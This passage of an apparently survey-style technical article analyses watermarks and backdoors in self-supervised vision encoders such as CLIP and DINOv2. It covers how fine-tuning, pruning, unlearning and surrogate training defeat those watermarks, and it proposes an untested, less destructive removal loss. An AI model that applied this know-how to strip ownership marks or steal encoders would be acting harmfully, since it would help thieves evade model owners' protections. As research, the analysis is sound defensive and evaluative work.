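This shows that ArmSSL does not depend on the ResNet architecture. It is weaker evidence about Meta's DINOv2 models, because Jiang and colleagues trained their vision transformer on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset than Meta used. They also do not report downstream accuracy for this encoder, so the watermark's effect on accuracy is unknown.

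ArmSSL may also suit CLIP, although Jiang and colleagues did not test it on CLIP. Its reference loss, like similar losses in SSLGuard and Wu's watermark, keeps the embeddings of clean images aligned with CLIP's text embeddings.

### VLPMarker adds a matrix after both encoders

Tang and colleagues' own method, VLPMarker, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. The owner runs an embedding service for pictures and text, and multiplies every embedding by a secret square matrix $W$ before sending it to the customer. If $W$ is orthogonal, meaning that $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix, then for any image embedding $v$ and text embedding $t$

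$$(Wv) \cdot (Wt) = v^\top W^\top W t = v \cdot t$$

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the embeddings, so the cosine similarity between any image and caption stays the same. Zero-shot classification and image search therefore work as before.

The trigger is a set of 1,024 mismatched pairs of pictures and texts. Tang and colleagues chose 26 common kinds of object, collected public pictures and captions that combined two or three of them, and shuffled the captions. They then trained $W$ to bring the two halves of each false pair together:

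$$\min_W \lVert WV - WT \rVert_F$$

where the columns of $V$ and $T$ are the pictures' and texts' embeddings and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Between these updates, a correction pulls $W$ back towards an orthogonal matrix:

$$W \leftarrow (1 + \beta) W - \beta (W W^\top) W, \qquad \beta = 0.01$$

If $W$ stretches a direction by a factor $s$, the correction changes this factor to $s + \beta(s - s^3)$, which is closer to 1. Training took less than 30 seconds on one V100 card.

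These two steps work against each other. An exactly orthogonal matrix preserves every cosine, so it cannot bring a false pair closer together. The trigger works only to the extent that $W$ is not orthogonal. Tang and colleagues report that the average cosine of the false pairs rose by 0.39, which requires $W$ to stretch some directions about 1.5 times as much as others. They describe $W$ as close to orthogonal because its eigenvalues have absolute values near 1, but a matrix with such eigenvalues can still stretch some directions far more than others.

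The published distances do not fit either. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a 0.39 rise in the cosine should have reduced it by 0.78, but the reported fall is 0.014. For a comparison matrix trained without the correction, the cosine rose by 0.163 and the squared distance fell by 0.306, which is roughly what the formula predicts. The 0.39 figure is doubtful until someone explains the discrepancy.

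Watermarking had very little effect on usefulness. The largest drop across six datasets was 0.2 percentage points, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 75.4%.

To check a suspect service, the owner needs its image and text embeddings. In the *trigger test*, the owner sends the false pairs and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distribution of their cosine similarities differs from that of the original model. In the *inversion test*, the owner sends ordinary pictures and texts, multiplies the returned embeddings by $W^{-1}$ and measures how closely the results match the original model's embeddings.

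Tang and colleagues tried both tests on a surrogate, which the thief made by training OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, to copy the service's embeddings for three million captioned pictures. In the trigger test, the false pairs' cosines were 0.116 higher than in the original model, with a $p$-value below $10^{-8}$. In the inversion test, the average cosine was 0.998. When the thief also moved every number in each embedding one place along, the trigger test gave the same result, because such a shift preserves cosines, but the inversion test stopped working. SSLGuard's decoder also lacks protection against reordering.

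The owner can also give each customer a different matrix and find out later whose copy leaked. In a trial with 1,024 customers, the inversion test identified the right customer every time.

However, the trigger test could easily flag an innocent service as using a stolen model. It checks for a difference from the owner's original model, and a CLIP model trained by someone else will give different cosines for many reasons. The unmarked baseline in the experiments was the original model compared with itself, which naturally gave a $p$-value of 1. The inversion test is more specific, since an independent model's embeddings should not line up with the owner's after multiplication by $W^{-1}$, but a thief can defeat it by reordering the numbers in the embeddings.

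VLPMarker also does not protect against a direct copy. CLIP's weights carry no mark, and a thief who steals them along with the matrix can leave the matrix out.

### ActiveMark and RandMark carry a message

*ACTIVEMARK* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) places the watermark inside the vision transformer. The owner takes 1,000 secret images from ImageNet and assigns each a random 32-bit message. After an image passes through the first blocks, a small network combines the message with the first channel of the image's internal representation, and its output replaces that channel. The altered representation passes through the remaining blocks, and a second small network, the decoder, reads 32 bits from the final embedding.

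Training adjusts the later blocks and the two small networks together, with the loss

$$L = \lVert q(x) - \tilde{q}(x) \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert m - m' \rVert_1$$

where $q(x)$ and $\tilde{q}(x)$ are the outputs of the original and the marked later blocks for a picture $x$, $m$ is the inserted message and $m'$ the decoded one. The first term protects the encoder's usefulness and the second makes the message readable. Marking took about 35 minutes on one A100 card.

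The model does not store the messages, so the owner supplies them again at verification to test whether the decoder can read them after they pass through the later blocks.

How reliably the message can be recovered depends heavily on the block where it is inserted. In large transformers, a few internal values become extremely large from a certain block onwards, and Chistyakova and Pautov guessed that this block would be the best place for the message. In CLIP, it is block 12 of 24. With the message inserted there, the decoder recovered all 32 bits for 93.8% of the pictures. At block 11 it recovered none of the messages completely, and at block 1 it got about 16 bits wrong, no better than chance. The large values probably don't fully explain these results, because the rate of full recovery was 96.0% at block 13, 48.3% at block 14 and 94.0% at block 15.

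Their later method, RandMark, fine-tunes the whole encoder. The owner adds random noise to a secret picture several times, combines each noisy copy with the message and decodes the resulting embeddings. The test averages the number of wrong bits over the copies. Chistyakova and Pautov are inconsistent about where the message enters. They define the output of the network that inserts it as an embedding, but in the loss they pass that output to the image encoder like a picture, and their description of the experiments matches the loss.

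The access the owner needs depends on how the message enters the model. If it enters with the picture, RandMark requires only embedding access. ActiveMark requires the owner to stop the suspect model halfway, change its internal values and let it continue. No embedding service offers this, so the owner would need the suspect's weights, for example through a court order. Neither method works on a classifier that returns only labels.

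Whether these methods are backdoors depends on whether the trigger is in the input image. ActiveMark plants a hidden behaviour that the owner activates through a change inside the network. No image that a customer could send contains the trigger, so ActiveMark is not a backdoor in the usual sense. RandMark is a backdoor if its message enters with the image. In that case it resembles SSLGuard, except that the added signal differs from image to image.

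Both papers tested a watermarked DINOv2 encoder after fine-tuning all its layers for new tasks and, separately, after removing its smallest weights. The table gives the share of the 1,000 secret pictures whose message the decoder still recovered with at most a few wrong bits.

| Change to the encoder | ActiveMark | RandMark |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to classify products | 99.8% to 100% | 87.0% |
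| Fine-tuning to classify pets | 84.2% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning to outline food in pictures | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Removing 20% of the weights | 100% | 100% |
| Removing 40% of the weights | 49.5% | 100% |

ActiveMark seems to survive fine-tuning better than RandMark, while RandMark survives heavy pruning better. The fine-tuning comparison is uncertain because, for two rival methods, RandMark's paper lists scores on product pictures that are identical to those the earlier paper lists for its pet-image classifier. If both sets of scores come from the pet-image classifier, RandMark's 87.0% should be compared with ActiveMark's 84.2%.

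RandMark's watermark also survived in CLIP after five rounds of training on image segmentation. The decoder still recovered it with a score of 0.97, while an older method based on random changes to the weights scored zero.

Neither watermark appeared in two unmarked models, CLIP and a variant of DINOv2. With five wrong bits allowed, a model that answered at random would pass on about one picture in 17,700, so even the 49.5% after heavy pruning is far above chance. But if the table uses the same five-bit tolerance, that result contradicts the paper's own error estimate. Chistyakova and Pautov calculate that a copy, including a pruned one, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing on fewer than 750 of the 1,000 pictures, yet one of their six altered copies passed on only 495. The calculation makes the same independence assumption as RandMark's, but pruning damages the message in many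 pictures at once.

### The largest models tested

Tang and colleagues tested VLPMarker on a version of CLIP with about 1 billion parameters, the largest model in any of these tests. The false pairs' cosines rose by 0.32, the same as on a version with 82 million parameters. Model size should matter little here, because VLPMarker trains a matrix whose dimensions depend only on the length of the embedding. Chistyakova and Pautov used ActiveMark to watermark a CLIP encoder with 24 blocks, a depth that usually means about 300 million parameters.

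None of these papers tests SigLIP 2 or the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. RandMark and ArmSSL would have to fine-tune all of DINOv3, which takes far more memory than the single GPUs used in most of these experiments have. ActiveMark would train only the later blocks, but the owner would first have to find out which block works.

Some newer work watermarks complete systems instead of encoders. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) marks models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. The owner hides a secret message in the camera images during fine-tuning and trains a detector to recognise the model's reaction to it. To verify ownership, the owner swaps special modules into the suspect model. This probably requires access to the model's internals, as ActiveMark does.

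## Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting a stolen encoder

A thief with a direct copy of an encoder can change its weights before selling anything built on it. Fine-tuning for a new task is normal use, but it may accidentally damage the watermark, as may pruning the encoder to make it smaller. A thief would use overwriting or unlearning only to defeat the owner's watermark.

In the mildest attack, the thief freezes the encoder and trains only a new classifier. Wu and colleagues include this among their fine-tuning attacks, but it changes none of the encoder's weights. The backdoor therefore stays intact, and the classifier can hide it only by giving triggered and clean images the same label.

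### Why fine-tuning often spares the watermark

When the thief fine-tunes every layer, each training step adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss $L_{\mathrm{task}}$ on the thief's own pictures:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_{\mathrm{task}}(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a small step, the owner's watermark loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{wm}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\mathrm{wm}} \cdot \nabla L_{\mathrm{task}}$$

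Fine-tuning weakens the watermark if the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the watermark loss have a negative dot product, meaning that the two goals conflict. But the thief's pictures don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them doesn't penalise the encoder for reacting to it. Two unrelated directions in a space of millions of weights are also nearly perpendicular, which keeps the dot product small.

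However, nothing in the thief's data preserves the watermark either. The watermark shares weights with the encoder's ordinary features, so small changes to those weights can add up over thousands of training steps and weaken it.

Fine-tuning can weaken backdoor watermarks in ordinary classifiers. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, including Adi's, on CIFAR-10. They trained and watermarked each classifier on 70% of the training images, then fine-tuned it on the other 30% at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. All five watermarks weakened, and none was consistently the most durable.

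Triggers that all shared one label usually lasted longer than triggers with several labels, most clearly in vision transformers. If the same holds for encoders, SSL-WM's single cluster should outlast ArmSSL's scattered pictures. Jiang and colleagues compared how easily scanners detect the two watermarks, but not how well they survive fine-tuning.

A weakened watermark can sometimes be restored. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned classifiers on the owner's original pictures, without any triggers, some watermarks returned, in the best cases completely. They explain that gentle fine-tuning leaves the weights close to a solution that fits both the original pictures and the triggers, and retraining on the original pictures moves the weights back to it. An owner could use this method only if the suspect service lets customers fine-tune its model, or if a neutral party does the retraining.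 The method worked worst for triggers made of text laid over ordinary pictures, which are the most similar to the patches used on encoders.

### Fine-tuning tests on encoders

The published tests differ greatly in how hard researchers tried to change the encoder. The first row of the table covers Wu's watermark.

| Watermark | Learning rate | Training pictures | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
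| Label changes | Not given | Downstream task | Not given | Trigger changes 81.9% to 87.0% of labels |
| SSL-WM on SimCLR, ordinary fine-tuning | Not given | Downstream task | Not given | Index 34.05 to 480.54 |
| SSL-WM, removal attempt | 0.00001 or 0.0001 | 30% of the task's test pictures | Until accuracy settled | Index well above 3 |
| ArmSSL | 0.001 | Downstream task | 30 to 100 passes over the data | $p$-value at most $1.8 \times 10^{-11}$ |

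Wu and colleagues' most informative result is for house numbers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 67% to 94.3%, so the encoder must have changed substantially, yet the trigger still changed 87.0% of the labels. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, and since fine-tuning normally raises accuracy, that run probably went wrong. The trigger's success rates before fine-tuning also seem to come from different encoders, as the rate for STL-10 matches SimCLR and the other two match MoCo v2. It is therefore uncertain how much these rates declined.

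Lv and colleagues fine-tuned their SimCLR encoder together with classifiers for four tasks. The outlier index was then 34.05 on CIFAR-10, 44.76 on STL-10 and 45.85 on CINIC-10. On traffic signs, the index rose from 53.43 to 480.54, and the classifier's accuracy improved from 64.3% to 98.0%.

As with CLIP, the higher index probably comes from the classifier's better accuracy, not a stronger watermark. With 43 classes, the entropy of the labels can drop by at most 5.43 bits, so an index of 480.54 requires a median absolute deviation below 0.008 bits across the clean sets. A drop of 0.034 bits is then enough to pass the threshold of 3, and moving about 4% of the triggered pictures into one class would cause it. A patch on a small traffic sign might do that to a classifier with no watermark too, and Lv and colleagues give no index for an unmarked SimCLR encoder after full fine-tuning.

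Their deliberate removal attempt was gentler, using 30% of the test images (only 3,000 for CIFAR-10) and a learning rate of 0.00001. At ten times that rate, accuracy became unstable on three tasks, but the watermark still passed verification easily.

Jiang and colleagues call their fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001 high, although Cong's group used 0.01 just to embed SSLGuard. The fine-tuning changed encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 little, so the watermark's survival in this test is weak evidence of robustness. Accuracy on traffic signs rose from 76.4% to 78.1%, while Lv's fine-tuning reached 98.0% with the same architecture, pretraining method and pretraining data.

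The ImageNet encoders provide a better example. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 95.6% on house numbers and from 77.3% to 93.5% on traffic signs, and the $p$-values stayed below $10^{-32}$.

Fine-tuning weakened ArmSSL in one test with embedding access. For a CIFAR-10 encoder, the $p$-value rose from $3.0 \times 10^{-58}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$. With the usual 200 pairs of pictures, this corresponds to a fall in the $t$ statistic from about 23 to 8.6, still well above the value of about 1.65 that the owner needs for a $p$-value of 0.05.

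Some encoder watermarks are less durable. Jiang and colleagues also retested one that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022, which trains the encoder to respond to a private alteration of the pictures, such as rotation. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 images removed it, raising the $p$-value from $1.7 \times 10^{-25}$ to 1. The watermark has no separate trigger and shows up in how the encoder treats ordinary pictures, which may be why training on ordinary pictures erases it.

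### Pruning

Pruning usually sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so removing weights that are already close to zero barely changes the sum, whether or not the input image contains the trigger.

Lv and colleagues suggest that another reason watermarks survive pruning is that triggered and ordinary pictures activate many of the same neurons. If so, a thief could not disable the encoder's response to triggered pictures without harming its response to ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues cite this as an observed phenomenon, but Lv and colleagues only suspected it.

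| Watermark | Weights removed | Downstream accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 60% | 73.7% | Trigger changes 88.1% of labels |
| Label changes | 80% | 65.0% | Trigger changes 60.0% of labels |
| Label changes | 95% | 46.4% | Trigger changes 28.5% of labels |
| SSL-WM | 90% | 11.9% to 22.3% | Fails, index below 3 |
| ArmSSL, confidences | 85% | 58.6% to 82.4% | Passes, highest $p$-value 0.0098 |
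| ArmSSL, confidences | 99% | 10.0% to 25.2% | Fails, $p$-value 1 |
| ArmSSL, embeddings | 60% | 77.8% and 79.1% | Passes |
| ArmSSL, embeddings | 85% | 41.3% and 55.4% | Fails, $p$-value 1 |

Wu and colleagues' figures do not clearly support their conclusion that pruning defeats the watermark only when it also ruins the classifier. With 80% of the weights removed, the trigger changed 60.0% of the labels. For an unmarked classifier in the same study, the figure was 54.9% on house numbers, so an owner who set a cautious threshold of 65% or 70% would miss the pruned copy. Accuracy was 12 points lower than with 20% of the weights removed, which is a serious loss, but a classifier with 65% accuracy on ten classes is still usable.

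SSL-WM fails at 90% pruning, but this is of little use to a thief because accuracy also dropped, to 11.9% on CIFAR-10, 22.3% on STL-10, 21.5% on CINIC-10 and 14.3% on traffic signs. Guessing would give 10% on the first three. The failure is also weak evidence about the watermark itself, because a classifier this poor may give most clean pictures the same few labels, leaving hardly any entropy for the trigger to remove.

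ArmSSL's confidence test passed on all ten combinations of encoder and task at up to 85% pruning. It came closest to failing on traffic signs, where the $p$-value was 0.0098 and accuracy had fallen from 76.4% to 65.6%. That $p$-value is below the threshold of 0.05, but it would not be enough for an owner who wanted stronger evidence, such as a $p$-value of 0.001, before making an accusation. The embedding test failed at 85%, and there are no results between 60% and 85%. A thief would be most interested in that range, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 79.1% to 41.3% within it.

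The clearest case of a thief evading detection is in SSLGuard. Cong and colleagues pruned their encoders either globally, removing the smallest weights in the whole network, or locally, removing the same share from each layer. The watermark rate stayed at 1.00 in most cases, but fell to 0.50 for one BYOL encoder with 40% of its weights removed. They present this as support for their threshold of 0.5, but their rule requires a rate above 0.5, so this encoder falls one picture out of 100 short of being detected.

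The pruned encoder also still performed well. Local pruning, the more damaging method, left 91.7% accuracy on STL-10 after removing 30% of the weights and 87.1% after removing 50%. Cong and colleagues note that the owner could lower the threshold, since every unmarked encoder they tested scored zero. A lower threshold would identify this encoder as stolen but raise the risk of false accusations.

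SSLGuard then fine-tuned the pruned encoders by training each one to reproduce the embeddings of the intact watermarked encoder. The watermark rate recovered along with accuracy, but this kind of training tends to restore the watermark. A real thief could instead use ordinary fine-tuning on labelled images for the downstream task, and SSLGuard reports no results for that.

Jiang and colleagues report that their pruning attacks took two to three times as long as planting the watermark, or roughly 12% to 18% of the total training time. That is a considerable amount of computing for a thief, but much less than training a new encoder would take.

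Adding noise to input images takes almost no effort and does not change the weights. Lv and colleagues added as much noise as they could without losing more than three points of accuracy. SSL-WM's index did not fall on any of the four tasks, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 99.45 to 167.50.

### Overwriting and unlearning

A thief can try to overwrite the watermark by adding a second one. Cong and colleagues tested this by running SSLGuard again on their marked encoders with a new trigger, decoder and secret vector. The original watermark rate stayed at 1.00 for all three encoders, while the new watermark's rate was between 0.98 and 1.00. Adding the second watermark trains the encoder on a different trigger and otherwise preserves its embeddings, so it should do little to disturb the first. Because the encoder now passes both tests, the owner and the thief can each claim to have marked it first.

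Lv and colleagues argue that overwriting would not work on SSL-WM either, because a thief who cannot recover the trigger would have to plant a different one, leaving the original in place. They did not test this. DECREE has since recovered patterns that closely resemble SSL-WM's trigger, so a thief may be able to target it.

Jiang and colleagues tested an attack by a thief who knows ArmSSL's trigger. The thief used BadEncoder, an early backdoor attack, to make the encoder represent pictures of one class with this trigger like pictures of another class. The watermark remained easy to detect, and in most cases the $p$-value became smaller. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 14.4 points.

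The result is unsurprising, because the attack gives the trigger a new effect instead of removing its effect. ArmSSL's test checks for any large shift in the confidences, so a thief should try to make the trigger have no effect.

Unlearning tries to make the encoder ignore the trigger. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the thief has the owner's verification pictures and knows how the watermark works, but does not know the trigger. The thief adds a different pattern to the pictures and trains the encoder to give each picture the same embedding with and without it. The encoder learned to ignore the thief's pattern but still responded to the owner's trigger. The watermark survived on all eight combinations of encoder and task, with $p$-values of at most $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on traffic signs from 76.4% to 69.1%.

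### A thief who knows the trigger and the method

In the hardest of these tests, the thief knows the trigger, the verification pictures and the whole method, and also has some of the pretraining data. The thief trains the encoder to minimise

$$L = -\psi \, \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \big| \cos\big(E(x_i), E(x'_i)\big) \big|$$

where $x_i$ is one of the $S$ verification pictures, $x'_i$ is the same picture with the trigger, and $\psi$ is a weight. This reverses the owner's watermark loss by bringing the two embeddings together instead of making them perpendicular.

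With $\psi = 0.5$, the encoder became useless. With $\psi = 0.1$, the thief removed the watermark from classifiers for traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN), but lost about 20% in accuracy. On the other tasks, the watermark barely passed verification. Jiang and colleagues conclude that effective removal sacrifices too much accuracy to be worthwhile.

The attack may have been needlessly destructive. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would minimise this loss perfectly, and the formula contains nothing to prevent that. A more careful thief could keep the stolen encoder $E$ as a fixed reference and train a copy $E'$ on

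$$L' = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(E'(x_j), E(x_j)\big) \Big) + \frac{\beta}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(E'(x'_i), E(x_i)\big) \Big)$$

where the $x_j$ are $N$ ordinary pictures and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures where they are, and the second moves each triggered picture back to the embedding of its clean version. The owner used a term like the first one when planting the watermark, which reduced accuracy by less than a point on average for the CIFAR-10 encoders. Removing it this way might cost about as little. Jiang and colleagues did not try this.

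Their tests of the attack's embedding-access version also omit learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, which a thief would naturally try. At $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, neither accuracy nor the watermark changed much, while at $10^{-3}$ both collapsed.

Knowing the trigger is a strong assumption for ArmSSL, which mostly evades DECREE. It is more realistic for SSL-WM and SSLGuard.

### Does removal have to ruin the encoder?

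For most of the attacks in these papers, a thief cannot remove the watermark without also ruining the encoder. Owners often defend a watermark by arguing that this is true of every attack, but these results do not establish that.

In principle, a thief could remove Wu's watermark, SSLGuard or ArmSSL without making the encoder less useful. The owner made each marked encoder by slightly changing a finished, unmarked one, so at least one encoder exists that is just as useful, has similar weights and carries no watermark. The thief's difficulty is finding that encoder or another like it. Ordinary classifiers may have many such unmarked versions. Ngo and colleagues cite a study by Gan and colleagues that found many watermark-free models close to a marked one.

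Researchers have already had this debate about classifiers. In *SoK*, a study presented at a 2022 security conference, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarks, including Adi's, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most of the watermarks' designers had tried only a few attacks. The study counted an attack as effective if it removed the watermark and kept accuracy close to the original. None of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack. No single attack removed them all, but combinations of attacks did, while accuracy stayed high.

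The encoder papers have mostly tested one attack at a time, but a thief could combine them by pruning an encoder heavily and then fine-tuning it on the downstream task. At 80% pruning, Wu's watermark was already hard to detect, and the main drawback for the thief was lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on labelled pictures could recover some of that accuracy without restoring the watermark, because the pictures don't contain the trigger.

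Newer methods for removing malicious backdoors do not require the trigger. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes one for users who suspect both their encoder and their training data. The method first makes the model unlearn the downstream task, then trains a small mask, with less than 1% as many parameters as the encoder, to recover the task on pictures the user trusts. The mask shows which of the encoder's channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature) contribute most to the clean task. A thief could use this method to keep those channels and discard the watermark, but it would probably fail if the watermark depends on the same channels, as Lv and colleagues suspect.

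*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with targeted removal. It tested backdoors in the adapters of two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. An adapter connects the image encoder to the language model. When LLaVA captioned photographs, five of six backdoors still had success rates above 83% after fine-tuning on clean data. On a question-answering task with Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean inputs fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

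The study's own method, OrthoPurify, can remove a backdoor without ruining the model. It reduced the success rate to 0% in every test, and in one case the caption score on clean pictures rose from 107.66 to 130.08. The method briefly fine-tunes a copy of the adapter on 64 clean examples as a reference, then removes from the original weight matrices the directions it attributes to the backdoor. The experiments did not include watermarked encoders, but vision transformers such as CLIP's and DINOv2 consist largely of the same kind of weight matrices, so a thief could try the method on them.

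## Copying an encoder by training a surrogate on its outputs

A thief who can only buy embeddings from the owner's service has no weights to fine-tune or prune, and has to train a surrogate encoder on those embeddings. Whether the watermark carries over to the surrogate depends on what information the embeddings contain.

### From queries to a surrogate

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, describe an attack that needs only one query per picture. The thief collects a small set $D$ of unlabelled pictures, sends each one to the service and stores the embedding $f_t(x)$ that comes back. They then give a new network $f_s$ random weights and train it to minimise

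$$L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

where $d$ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two vectors, $A(x)$ is a randomly flipped, recoloured or greyed version of $x$, and $\lambda$ is 20. The first term makes the surrogate reproduce the stored embeddings. The second makes it give an altered picture the same embedding as the original picture. The thief never asks the service about the altered pictures, because contrastive training has already taught the target encoder to treat a picture and its altered versions almost alike. The stored answer is close enough.

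Liu and colleagues tested how useful this shortcut is on a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. The thief trained the surrogate for 100 epochs on 2,500 ImageNet images. The table shows the accuracy of traffic-sign classifiers built on each encoder.

| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 80.7% |
| Surrogate, stored answers reused for altered pictures | 2,500 | 79.2% |
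| Surrogate, new query for every altered picture | 252,500 | 79.1% |
| Surrogate, no altered pictures | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| New encoder, trained with SimCLR on the thief's 2,500 pictures | 0 | 71.4% |

The surrogate keeps 98% of the original's accuracy. However, the last row shows that the thief could have reached 71.4% without sending any queries, so the stolen embeddings added about eight points. On house numbers, the surrogate scored 77.0% and the original 59.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the thief's ImageNet pictures resemble house numbers more than the CIFAR-10 pictures do. The surrogate was also a larger network, a ResNet-34, which may have helped. Downstream accuracy therefore shows that a surrogate is useful, but it is only a loose measure of how closely the surrogate copies the original.

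The attack also worked on three encoders that Liu and colleagues had not trained. They used 64,058 images for Google's SimCLR encoder, 113,000 for CLIP's image encoder, and 5,000 for Clarifai's commercial service, which charged $16 for the queries. Classifiers built on the surrogates reached at least 93% of the original accuracy on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. These narrow tasks don't test CLIP's breadth, which is why a thief would want it.

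Harder tasks require more queries. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) stole a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They used ImageNet pictures as queries and trained the surrogate with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's.

| Downstream task | Original | 50,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 250,000 queries |
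|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| STL-10 | 94.9% | 64.9% | 63.1% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 35.1% | 38.9% | 57.0% |

Good and poor surrogates score almost the same on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the surrogate was still 14 points behind after 250,000 queries. That many queries would cost $30 at Google's May 2026 price, so the thief could probably afford to send more.

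### Contrastive stealing

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, adapted SimCLR's loss to theft in an attack called Cont-Steal. For each picture $i$ in a batch of $N$, the thief makes two altered views, sends one ($x_i^t$) to the target encoder $E_T$ and gives the other ($x_i^s$) to the surrogate $E_S$. Writing $s_i$ for the surrogate's embedding $E_S(x_i^s)$ and $t_i$ for the target's embedding $E_T(x_i^t)$, the loss for picture $i$ is

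$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_k)/\tau) + \sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ the temperature. The loss pulls the surrogate's embedding towards the target's embedding of the same picture and pushes it away from the embeddings of all the other pictures, whichever network produced them. The other pictures serve as landmarks. Simple matching tells the surrogate only where one picture belongs, while this loss also uses its position relative to the rest of the batch.

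In one comparison, the attacker used STL-10 images to steal an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. A surrogate trained to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the encoder's reached 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. StolenEncoder reached 76.7%, the contrastive loss used by Dziedzic and colleagues 79.7%, and Cont-Steal 82.8%. The comparison does not include the number of queries each attack used. Cont-Steal's estimated cost of $10, at $1 per thousand queries, implies 10,000 queries. But the published algorithm creates a new augmented view of every image on each pass through the data, which would take many more queries unless the attacker stored and reused earlier outputs.

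Cont-Steal also works on larger models. When it queried CLIP's image encoder with STL-10 images, classifiers built on the surrogate and on the original gave the same label to 90.5% of images. For a vision transformer, the figure was 94.2%.

An owner can't predict which loss a thief will use to train a surrogate, and published results conflict on which loss works best. Liu and colleagues got 79.4% accuracy on traffic signs with Euclidean distance and 61.1% with cosine distance. Cong and colleagues found that cosine worked better in most of their tests, and their MoCo v2 surrogates trained with squared differences stayed below 50% on every task. The choice of loss matters for SSLGuard because it is designed to counter a thief who uses cosine.

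### Making the answers less useful

Before turning to watermarks, an owner might try to degrade the encoder's outputs just enough to ruin a surrogate trained on them. Liu and colleagues tried rounding each number in the embedding to one decimal place. On traffic signs, this cut honest customers' accuracy from 80.7% to 72.9%, while classifiers built on the thief's surrogate still reached 77.1%. Honest customers always have to work with rounded embeddings, but the thief needs them only to train the surrogate, which then produces unrounded ones.

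Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise to the encoder's outputs. Noise with a mean of 10 lowered the thief's accuracy from 66.3% to 56.9%, while a customer's accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 65.7%. Noise with a mean of zero barely affected the thief's accuracy, so most of the protection seems to come from the constant shift, which a thief who noticed it could try to subtract.

A service can also look for suspicious customers. Dziedzic and colleagues could partly recognise a thief who sends two altered versions of each picture, but StolenEncoder sends each picture only once. Jiang and colleagues describe a newer defence, B4B, which tracks how much of the embedding space a customer's queries cover. It adds rapidly growing noise to the embeddings of customers who cover a lot of the space, and transforms each customer's embeddings differently. Jiang and colleagues object that this takes constant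 monitoring and cannot prevent every theft, so the owner still needs a way to prove theft afterwards.

### Why the watermark usually disappears

StolenEncoder's loss uses the target encoder's outputs only on the pictures in $D$, none of which contains the trigger. The loss therefore doesn't train the surrogate to copy the target's response to triggered pictures.

Keeping the encoder useful to customers also makes the watermark less likely to reach a surrogate. Wu's watermark, SSLGuard and ArmSSL all train the marked encoder to give ordinary pictures nearly the same embeddings as the unmarked one. The closer those embeddings are, the less of the watermark a thief can copy by querying the encoder with ordinary pictures, and the resulting surrogate is nearly the same as one trained on the unmarked encoder's outputs. A direct copy keeps the watermark because the planted response is already in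 the weights.

Sha and colleagues tested this with BadEncoder, a backdoor attack that makes downstream classifiers assign pictures containing a trigger to a chosen class. They planted the backdoor in a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, stole the encoder with Cont-Steal, and built classifiers on the surrogate. The watermark rate is the share of triggered pictures that these classifiers assign to the chosen class.

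| Downstream task | Marked encoder | Surrogate | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| STL-10 | 99.9% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| House numbers | 99.9% | 30.3% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

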